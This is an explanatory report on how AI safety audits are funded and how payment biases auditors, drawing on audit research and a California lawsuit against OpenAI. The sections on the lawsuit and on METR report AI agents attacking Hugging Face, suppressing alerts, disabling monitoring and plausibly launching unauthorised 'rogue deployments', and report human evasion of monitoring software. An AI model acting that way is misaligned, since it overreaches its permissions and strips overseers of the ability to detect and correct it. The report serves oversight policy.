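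Six companies signed a separate White House accord in September, but their promise to accept outside assessment does not replace the government's own criteria and results. Parties that leave hazardous records with a government institute still need to agree on what it will publish. Otherwise, the government may hold all the evidence from a test without even naming the model.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

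On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, which under California law means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

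The state's lawyers write that OpenAI "recently admitted" the figure to the California Attorney General's Office, but in their introduction to the complaint they don't specify how. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on 1 October, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His lawyers say the replies to their subpoenas consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. The figure may therefore have come from one of the briefings that OpenAI says it gave the office.

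It is also unclear what OpenAI counted. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office was less careful when it called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A loss of control could be a serious break-in or an agent visiting a website it was supposed to avoid. Outsiders can't tell how many were serious without a description of each incident, which the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

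OpenAI denies that it has stonewalled the state. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), a company spokesperson says that OpenAI has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has also published a technical report and an independent report on that attack. The two accounts could both be true, because a company can brief officials repeatedly without giving them the logs they would need to check the briefings.

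The lawsuit may give the state better access. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so it also has a financial reason to pursue the details of each violation, not just a total. But Myrow warns that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial. Even at trial, a judge can seal documents that contain trade secrets or security details.

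Discovery also can't produce evidence that nobody recorded or kept. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. The smaller incidents may be harder to reconstruct. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* says Bonta noted OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during one of the incidents, OpenAI's records may lack information that no subpoena or court order could recover.

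## How a fee from the audited company changes the audit

A complete file shows what an auditor examined and concluded, but not what a different auditor would have concluded. When the developer pays for an audit, it also chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm again. It usually wants a favourable report, because an adverse one could delay a release, worry customers or attract a regulator's attention. The auditor knows this before starting work, so the prospect of being rehired can influence the audit even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions next year's contract. A ban on contingent fees, like the one in Illinois, therefore addresses only part of the problem.

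### How an audit becomes lenient

An auditor is deliberately lenient when it knows a problem is serious but plays it down to keep the client. In the invented Illinois audit, the auditors dropped their finding of a material deviation after the developer objected. They may have been protecting next year's fee, or the developer may have persuaded them. The drafts and emails would show that they dropped the finding, but perhaps not why.

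Auditors can also be biased without knowing it. They make many small judgements, such as whether an alarming transcript is a fluke or whether a late fix was good enough. An auditor who likes the client and hopes to return may settle most of these in the client's favour and sincerely believe each decision is right. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

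A client can get a favourable report even from a strict auditor by narrowing the scope of the audit. Suppose the contract covers only the public version of a model, tested in English for four days. The auditor may truthfully report that it found no serious problems, while the developer's own staff use a more capable version that nobody outside the company has tested.

Finally, the client can choose a more lenient auditor. Suppose five honest firms could assess a safeguard, and only one would consider its 70% refusal rate adequate. A developer that can guess which one, from earlier reports or a preliminary conversation, will hire that firm. The firm reports what it believes, but the public gets the most lenient of the five opinions. If other developers do the same, the stricter firms lose work and may close.

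Inspecting the auditor's records later is a good way to catch deliberate leniency. It is much less useful for catching a developer that shopped for an easy auditor, because an honest but undemanding auditor's records will look consistent.

### What next year's fee is worth

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard economic account of this problem. An auditor spends time in the first year learning how a client works, which makes later audits cheaper and more profitable. It loses those profits if the client replaces it, so the client has some power over it. But the auditor also earns profits from other clients, who may leave if they learn that it approved a false report. DeAngelo argued that these other profits work like a deposit that the auditor forfeits if somebody catches it cheating. A large firm has more to forfeit, so, other things being equal, it should be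 more independent of any one client.

Some invented figures show how the two pressures compare. An auditor expects a profit of $1 million a year from a developer for five more years. If it delivers an adverse report, there is a 60% chance that the developer will replace it. The expected cost of honesty is:

0.60 × 5 × $1 million = $3 million

If the auditor instead delivers a false clean report, it keeps the client. There is a 5% chance that somebody exposes the report, and exposure would cost $20 million in lost clients, legal claims and fines. The expected cost of leniency is:

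0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

Leniency is therefore $2 million cheaper. It stays cheaper until the chance of exposure reaches 15%, when both choices cost $3 million. This calculation does not include discounting, which gives less weight to later gains and losses. Since exposure may come long after the fees, discounting would probably make leniency look even better.

Two changes could reverse the result. If outsiders can later inspect the auditor's records, the chance of exposure might rise to 20%. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the chance of losing the work after an adverse report might fall to 10%. Some risk would remain because a developer could still complain about the auditor or lobby against it.

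| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest adverse report | Expected cost of a false clean report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses; records closed | $3 million | $1 million | Leniency, by $2 million |
| Developer chooses; records open to inspection | $3 million | $4 million | Honesty, by $1 million |
| Someone else assigns; records closed | $0.5 million | $1 million | Honesty, by $0.5 million |
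| Someone else assigns; records open to inspection | $0.5 million | $4 million | Honesty, by $3.5 million |

The size of the auditor also matters, as DeAngelo argued. A small evaluator with few other clients might have only $2 million to lose if its leniency were exposed. Honesty would cost it $3 million, so opening the records would not be enough to change its choice, even if exposure were certain.

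Having other clients strengthens the auditor's incentive to be honest, but doing other work for the same client weakens it by giving the auditor more to lose from an honest report. If the auditor in the example also made $2 million a year from advising the developer, an honest report would cost it an expected $9 million. The chance of a dishonest report being exposed would have to reach 45% before honesty made financial sense.

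Arthur Andersen had this kind of business with Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so by DeAngelo's argument it should have been among the hardest to influence. One explanation is that a firm's interests differ from those of its partners. Andersen could have survived losing Enron, but a partner who worked mainly for Enron had more reason to fear losing the client. Andersen later shredded its Enron papers, which shows that it expected exposure to harm the firm, but by then it was too late for that fear to make the audit honest.

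Few auditors do this calculation, and it can't represent one who wouldn't sign a false report at any price. Researchers have studied audits in other industries to find out how much fees matter in practice.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. At the plants in the trial, private auditors visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimneys, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

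The system already had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw certification for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some measurements and made up the readings.

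The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system that had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
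- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, such as soot, in chimney gases, the auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

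| Plants | Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, and the remaining cluster of particle readings suggests that some continued.

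Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were less likely to report that a plant complied when they worked under the new one. The results therefore don't come from better auditors volunteering for the new system. They also suggest that auditors can avoid bias, since many could measure pollution accurately and report what they found once it was in their interest to do so.

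About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It often ordered plants to close or cut off their electricity if they polluted at more than ten times the limit, but rarely if they were just above it. Accurate reports therefore led mainly the plants at risk of these penalties to clean up.

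The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They also argue that some of the changes would probably fail on their own. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could shop for a lenient one. If colleges re-checked readings but plants hired the auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and return some of it to the plant.

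There is some evidence on one of the parts, linking auditors' pay to accuracy. When this began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those under the old one. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have caused part of the jump. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges.

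### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. By using Moody's as a benchmark, the researchers could rule out a general improvement in the bonds as the cause. The higher ratings reduced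 the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in 1974.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had lower credit quality. This is what one would expect if issuers had gained bargaining power.

A higher rating can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. An issuer that pays for a rating might share more of its private information with the agency. Both explanations could be true, since an agency could learn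 more about its clients and also give the best-paying ones the benefit of the doubt. But the second study is a reason for caution about ending developer payment in AI, because an AI auditor also depends on the developer's cooperation.

The harm was clearer in the ratings of mortgage-backed securities, bundles of home loans that banks sold to investors before the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl's opinion piece, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. Strict agencies lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten their survival. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of these securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

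Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that may include mortgage-backed securities. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Differences between the two teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency later downgraded. The agency evidently had staff who could see the risk, but they didn't deal with the clients.

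### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing brands, toy companies and other buyers hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent does, so researchers can compare the two arrangements.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry, could not explain the results. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 0.6 fewer per audit against an average of 6.5.

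The study was observational. Buyers nearly always decided who paid, and a buyer that made its suppliers pay might also have cared less about the results. However, interviewees told the researchers that the decision did not depend on a factory's record of violations. The researchers had no independent count of violations, so they couldn't tell how many the auditors missed when the buyer paid.

Payment was only one of several influences of roughly the same size. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, perhaps because returning auditors look for the same problems or become too friendly with the managers. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and better-trained teams reported more than less-trained ones. A careful buyer would therefore consider who is on the audit team as well as who pays for it.

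How much an 8% reduction matters depends on which violations the auditors leave out. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. Short and colleagues mention the case to show how badly an audit can fail, but they do not claim that payment caused the failure.

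### Auditors' warnings about failing companies

Researchers who study financial audits often look at going-concern opinions, which auditors issue when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business over the coming year. Companies dislike these warnings because they can scare off lenders and customers. If fees make auditors lenient, clients that pay more should receive fewer warnings.

Some researchers have found no such pattern. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between an auditor's tendency to issue warnings and its fees from the client, whether for auditing, for other work or in total. The results held up under several other ways of analysing the data.

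In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors were less likely to issue a warning when a client paid more for non-audit work. Callaghan, Parkash and Singhal (2009) note a similar conflict among earlier studies, which found that non-audit fees had no effect on warnings to distressed American companies, but that bankrupt Australian companies that paid higher fees received fewer warnings. They suggest that differences between the two legal systems may partly explain the conflict.

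Fewer warnings don't always mean worse audits. Accountants have long argued that doing other work for a client teaches them things that improve the audit. For example, an auditor who has helped restructure a company's debts may have good reason to think the company will survive.

The lack of an effect in the American data is only limited reassurance about AI audits. These researchers compared clients that paid more with clients that paid less, but every client paid its own auditor. If the need to please clients made all auditors slightly too lenient, the comparison could miss it. A missing going-concern warning is also unusually easy to notice, because the company goes bankrupt and its investors ask why nobody warned them. Auditors who fear lawsuits may be careful about these warnings and less careful about judgements that nobody is likely to revisit.

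Companies sometimes prefer a stricter auditor. In a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies preferred audit firms that had done better in PCAOB inspections. A company that needs to raise money may benefit from an auditor that investors trust. This gives auditors a commercial reason to be strict, but only if investors know which auditors are good and care about the difference.

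### The Brumadinho dam

A lenient safety certificate can lead to deaths. On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and released mining waste that killed 270 people. In 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable under a contract with its owner, the mining company Vale.

In its technical report, TÜV SÜD gave the dam a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which waste that looks solid suddenly flows like a liquid. At a factor of 1, a dam is only just strong enough to stand. Specialists consulted by Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer expected the dam to fail the assessment and Vale to press the firm on whether it would sign anyway.

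In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. They alleged that Vale had replaced the engineering firm Tractebel after it declined to certify the dam, and that TÜV SÜD had certified it in the hope of more work from Vale. If the prosecutors are right, Vale shopped for an auditor and TÜV SÜD was deliberately lenient. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

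In July 2019 a state judge ordered Vale to pay for all the damage the collapse had caused. The ruling did not establish why TÜV SÜD's engineers signed, so it is not proof that the fee caused the disaster.

Even without a finding on motive, the case shows why the full report matters as well as the certificate. Another engineer who read the report before the collapse could have asked why a figure of 1.09 was acceptable.

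### How far this evidence applies to AI

The measured effects range from little or none in some American financial audits to the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the chance of exposure varied too. Investors could sue the auditors of American companies, and factory auditors reported to brands that wanted to avoid a scandal. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were useless.

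By this measure, AI auditing currently looks more like Gujarat than Wall Street. Few outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, and the public sees only part of the evidence. An auditor's mistake may stay hidden for years because a model that could help somebody build a weapon seems harmless until somebody tries to use it for that. Even after an accident, it may be hard to show that the auditor knew of the danger.

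Developers also have a good deal of power over auditors because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that loses one client can't easily find another. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many AI assessors are small and could come to rely on regular contracts from one company. Their staff may also own shares in a developer where they used to work, or hope to get a job at one they assess. In the worked calculation, all of these would increase the loss from being honest.

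Customers may put less pressure on AI auditors than investors put on financial ones. Most investors want to know if a company is about to fail. Scholl argues that some AI buyers would welcome an auditor that demanded little, because they would take light oversight as a sign that the developer was focusing on useful features. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could also fall on people who never bought it.

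Some differences favour AI evaluators. Many work for non-profits and chose the job because they worry about dangerous models. They can also build their reputations by finding something alarming, though this could tempt them to exaggerate. The worked example assumes an auditor that wants only money, so it probably describes these evaluators poorly.

An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs access to the developer's models. If it annoys the developer, it may lose the chance to test the next model, and without access it can't do the work its donors support. In the worked sum, the value of future access would replace future profit. Refusing fees therefore makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer, but not fully independent of it.

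An AI auditor's conclusion is also harder to check than a pollution reading. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Similarly, a second evaluator could catch invented benchmark scores by repeating the benchmark on the same version of the model, if the developer preserved it. But no instrument can measure whether a developer's safeguards are "strong". If payment distorts AI audits, it will probably do so mostly through judgements like this one and through the choice of what to test, and repeating the benchmarks would not reveal either distortion.

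Somebody also has to act on accurate reports. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. An honest audit might therefore improve what the public knows about a model without making the developer change it.

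The Gujarat trial is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and AI auditors probably do too. But nobody should expect to cut false reports by 80% just by sending the developer's fee through a fund if the developer still chooses its auditor and no one repeats any of the tests.

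## Choosing how the auditor is paid

Whoever controls an auditor's pay can stop it, so the auditor is likely to keep their wishes in mind. When the developer pays, the auditor is evaluating the party that controls its pay. Donors, taxpayers or insurers could pay instead, or developers could pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. These arrangements give someone else the power to hire and dismiss auditors, but that party will have interests too.

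Most organisations that assess AI are funded by a mixture of donations and developers' fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. They did not recommend a replacement for this model because there was little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. As of autumn 2026, the new laws in Illinois and California still allowed a developer to choose and pay its own auditor.

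### Developer-pays and its defenders

In the simplest arrangement, the developer picks an auditor and pays the fee. Work can start as soon as the two agree on terms, taxpayers pay nothing, and the developer has some reason to cooperate with a firm it chose.

The best-known defenders of having developers pay their auditors want the state to license those auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation likens his version to bank supervision, and Fathom, a non-profit, has turned it into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out the defenders' reasoning before criticising it. The defenders argue that legislators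 and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers, they say, are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods. The government would set the safety outcomes and could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to achieve them.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can answer the same question differently depending on its version, its settings or chance, so a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. Evaluators therefore have to keep testing, which is easier for a specialist firm with a standing contract than for an agency that visits once a year.

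Scholl expects competition to have the opposite effect. Once a verifier has met the government's minimum, its clients will mostly want their certificates quickly and cheaply, so verifiers will compete on speed and price. A licence may not prevent this, since the US government had certified the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities. Penalties are not always a strong deterrent either. Scholl cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who faced a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The threat to withdraw a licence could be similarly weak against an AI verifier that served most developers.

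The version Hadfield developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic partly addresses this, because the private regulator could penalize a developer without dropping it as a client. Without that power, a verifier could punish a developer only by giving up income. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal lacks this feature.

LawAI objects to the same conflict of interest and finds it in most current proposals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess the largest developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection would make a lenient report less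 risky for the verifier without reducing the risks of an honest one.

Small auditors might refuse to work on the riskiest models if a single lawsuit could ruin them, which is a good reason to give auditors some protection from liability. Brundage and colleagues, who point out this risk, would protect only auditors who worked in good faith and followed established practice. A careless auditor could still be liable under their proposal, whereas the June draft would have protected it.

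### Which safeguard answers which failure

Defenders of developer-pays can also point to the rules that other professions use to protect paid auditors from their clients. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, applies some of these rules to individual evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits pay that depends on the results.

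Much of AEF-1 concerns the evaluator's working conditions rather than money. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the audit's scope, its methods and how the findings are presented. Rules on fees can't stop a developer from narrowing the audit, but these conditions make that harder.

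Brundage and colleagues propose a longer list for audits of whole companies. The table combines the two sets of rules and adds rotation, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends for reducing familiarity between an evaluator and a developer it assesses repeatedly.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No contingent fee | A bonus for a clean report | The hope of another contract next year |
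| Limit on income from any one client | Leniency to keep a client the auditor can't afford to lose | There are few frontier developers to share the work among |
| Limits on consulting for audit clients | Leniency to protect a larger advisory business, as at Arthur Andersen | The audit fee itself |
| No shares for the lead auditor; disclosure by everyone else | Personal profit from a favourable report | Shares held through index funds, and by junior staff |
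| Waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer | Going easy on former colleagues or a future employer | Friendships, and a smaller pool of experts |
| Public disclosure of financial and advisory ties | Hidden conflicts | Readers see the tie but not its effect |
| Auditor controls scope and methods; standard contract terms | Narrow audits, and shopping for an auditor that accepts worse terms | Shopping for an auditor with lenient opinions |
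| Rotation | Familiarity and unconscious bias | The new auditor has to learn how the company works |
| An overseer of auditors | Deliberate leniency that nobody would otherwise discover | It needs legal powers and money of its own |

Some of these rules fit the AI industry poorly, including the limit on income from one client. In other professions the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an auditor earned equal fees from the six companies that signed the White House accord and had no other income, each would supply about 17%. Even an auditor with every major American developer as a client would therefore break a 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take on clients that don't develop frontier models, but they might then have less time to keep up with the newest models.

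The rules on staff have a similar problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and own its shares, which they may not be able to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly, but let others on the team work after disclosing theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left the developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor. The risk is that the subcontractor does all the important work and the lead auditor only makes the audit look independent. Brundage and colleagues think requiring the lead auditor's signature would help, and cite research in which this requirement improved the results of financial audits.

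Returning auditors reported fewer violations in the factory study, which is a reason to rotate auditors. But a new auditor may spend weeks learning what its predecessor already knew. Rotating staff within the same firm would preserve more knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep its client.

An overseer would do the most to raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to be a non-profit like the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to inspect auditors, fine them and remove their credentials. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges re-checked chimneys in Gujarat. A non-profit could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit people who have offers from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would put many outsiders on its board and let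 several governments appoint members, so that neither the industry nor a single government controls it.

Even with all these rules, a developer could shop for an honest but undemanding firm. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the auditor.

### Refusing fees and living on donations

An evaluator can refuse money from developers, as AVERI does, and ask donors for funding instead. It can then choose what to study, as long as a developer gives it access.

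METR shows how much an evaluator can do with donations. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it announced about $38 million from a collaborative funding initiative for a project with the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR's own work. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR credits donors with helping it hire researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff.

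In those months METR published a risk report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. A company seeking good publicity would not have paid for these findings, so it seems donors can support critical work. But METR could do the work only because all four companies agreed to it.

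Donations don't remove every financial tie to a developer, because evaluators also need computing power and access to models, which developers often provide free. Suppose an evaluator receives $2 million in donations and uses $1 million worth of free credits from developers. Its accounts show no income from developers, but developers supply a third of its resources and can withdraw their support after an unwelcome report.

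Adan and colleagues treat grants and credits differently for this reason. They count a grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor can't take it back at will during the funded period, but they count credits as only partly under its control. They examined 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access they relied on had at most partial independence. This result partly follows from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes being able to keep working without fear of losing access. Still, the definition is sensible, and evaluators of frontier models rely on developers in the same way.

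Donors can influence an evaluator as well. A donor may own shares in a developer, or care so much about one kind of risk that the evaluator neglects the others. Having several donors helps reduce this influence, as do grants that run for several years and don't depend on particular findings. An evaluator that refuses fees should publish what its main donors give, as METR did with this grant, and what its free credits are worth.

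Former colleagues are a subtler influence on evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. People who share friends and a view of which risks matter may overlook the same problems, whoever pays them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by hiring from other fields. They can also adopt a practice from forensic laboratories, which check how reliable their analysts are by having them examine test samples.

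Donations also limit how much evaluators can do. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the amount of assessment AI now needs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. That may be enough to study a few models in depth, but not to audit every developer every year.

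### A levy and a common fund

Developers have plenty of money, so several writers want them to pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Each developer would pay into a common fund, which would pick and pay the auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a version in 2025 that would not need a new law. Companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so the largest contribution would have been:

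0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The smallest sum would have been about $10 million. Koivula and Tlaie consider these sums comparable to the audit fees of large listed companies. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together, but an independent non-profit would run the fund, check that assessors are qualified and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

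Capital spending is an imperfect basis for the charge because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little of it, even if its models are among the most advanced. The fund would need to count rented computing power too, or companies could reduce their contributions by renting computers instead of buying them.

A voluntary fund also depends on its contributors' goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue, and nobody else is obliged to provide them.

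Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a compulsory levy. They work for organisations with an interest in a bigger market for independent evaluation, but their proposal is more detailed than most. One public body would decide which verifiers are qualified. A fund administrator, under that body but governed separately, would collect the money and assign the work. Developers and verifiers would have no role in governing the fund.

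A verifier would bid for an audit by submitting a plan that sets out its questions, methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would reject bids with inadequate expertise, security or staffing, then compare prices among the rest. The developer could object that a verifier had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay in stages as the verifier collected its data, delivered an evidence file and submitted its report. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had done the work, followed the plan and explained any changes to it. A verifier would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bounty on failures could tempt it to exaggerate.

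Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto. A fund that didn't pay for re-checks would leave out part of what worked in Gujarat.

The size of the levy needs some thought. Suppose six developers each need a $5 million audit, and the fund adds 20% for repeat tests and administration:

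6 × $5 million × 1.2 = $36 million

If they shared this equally, each would pay $6 million. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but only 0.012% for one with $50 billion. A levy that rises with a company's size would be fairer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale that also reflects how much work each audit needs.

Scholl argues that assigning auditors at random removes the competitive incentive that Hadfield and Fathom were counting on, because a verifier would get the same amount of work whether or not it improved its methods. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by basing assignments partly on earlier quality reviews, so verifiers would still compete, but to impress the fund instead of the developer. How well this works depends on whether the fund can recognise a good audit. It could check whether a verifier followed its plan and have someone repeat the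 tests, but it would find it much harder to assess a verifier's judgement that safeguards are "strong". If the fund can't tell good work from bad, it may end up choosing familiar verifiers.

A developer may also be less open with an auditor it did not choose. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator make binding decisions about access, and would let the verifier conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. A developer could not then pass by withholding documents, but it could still be slow and unhelpful, and a verifier new to the company might not know what to ask for.

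Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet. Legislators would have to create them and make the levy enforceable, as they did when they funded the PCAOB. Until then, developers who want audits have to hire auditors some other way.

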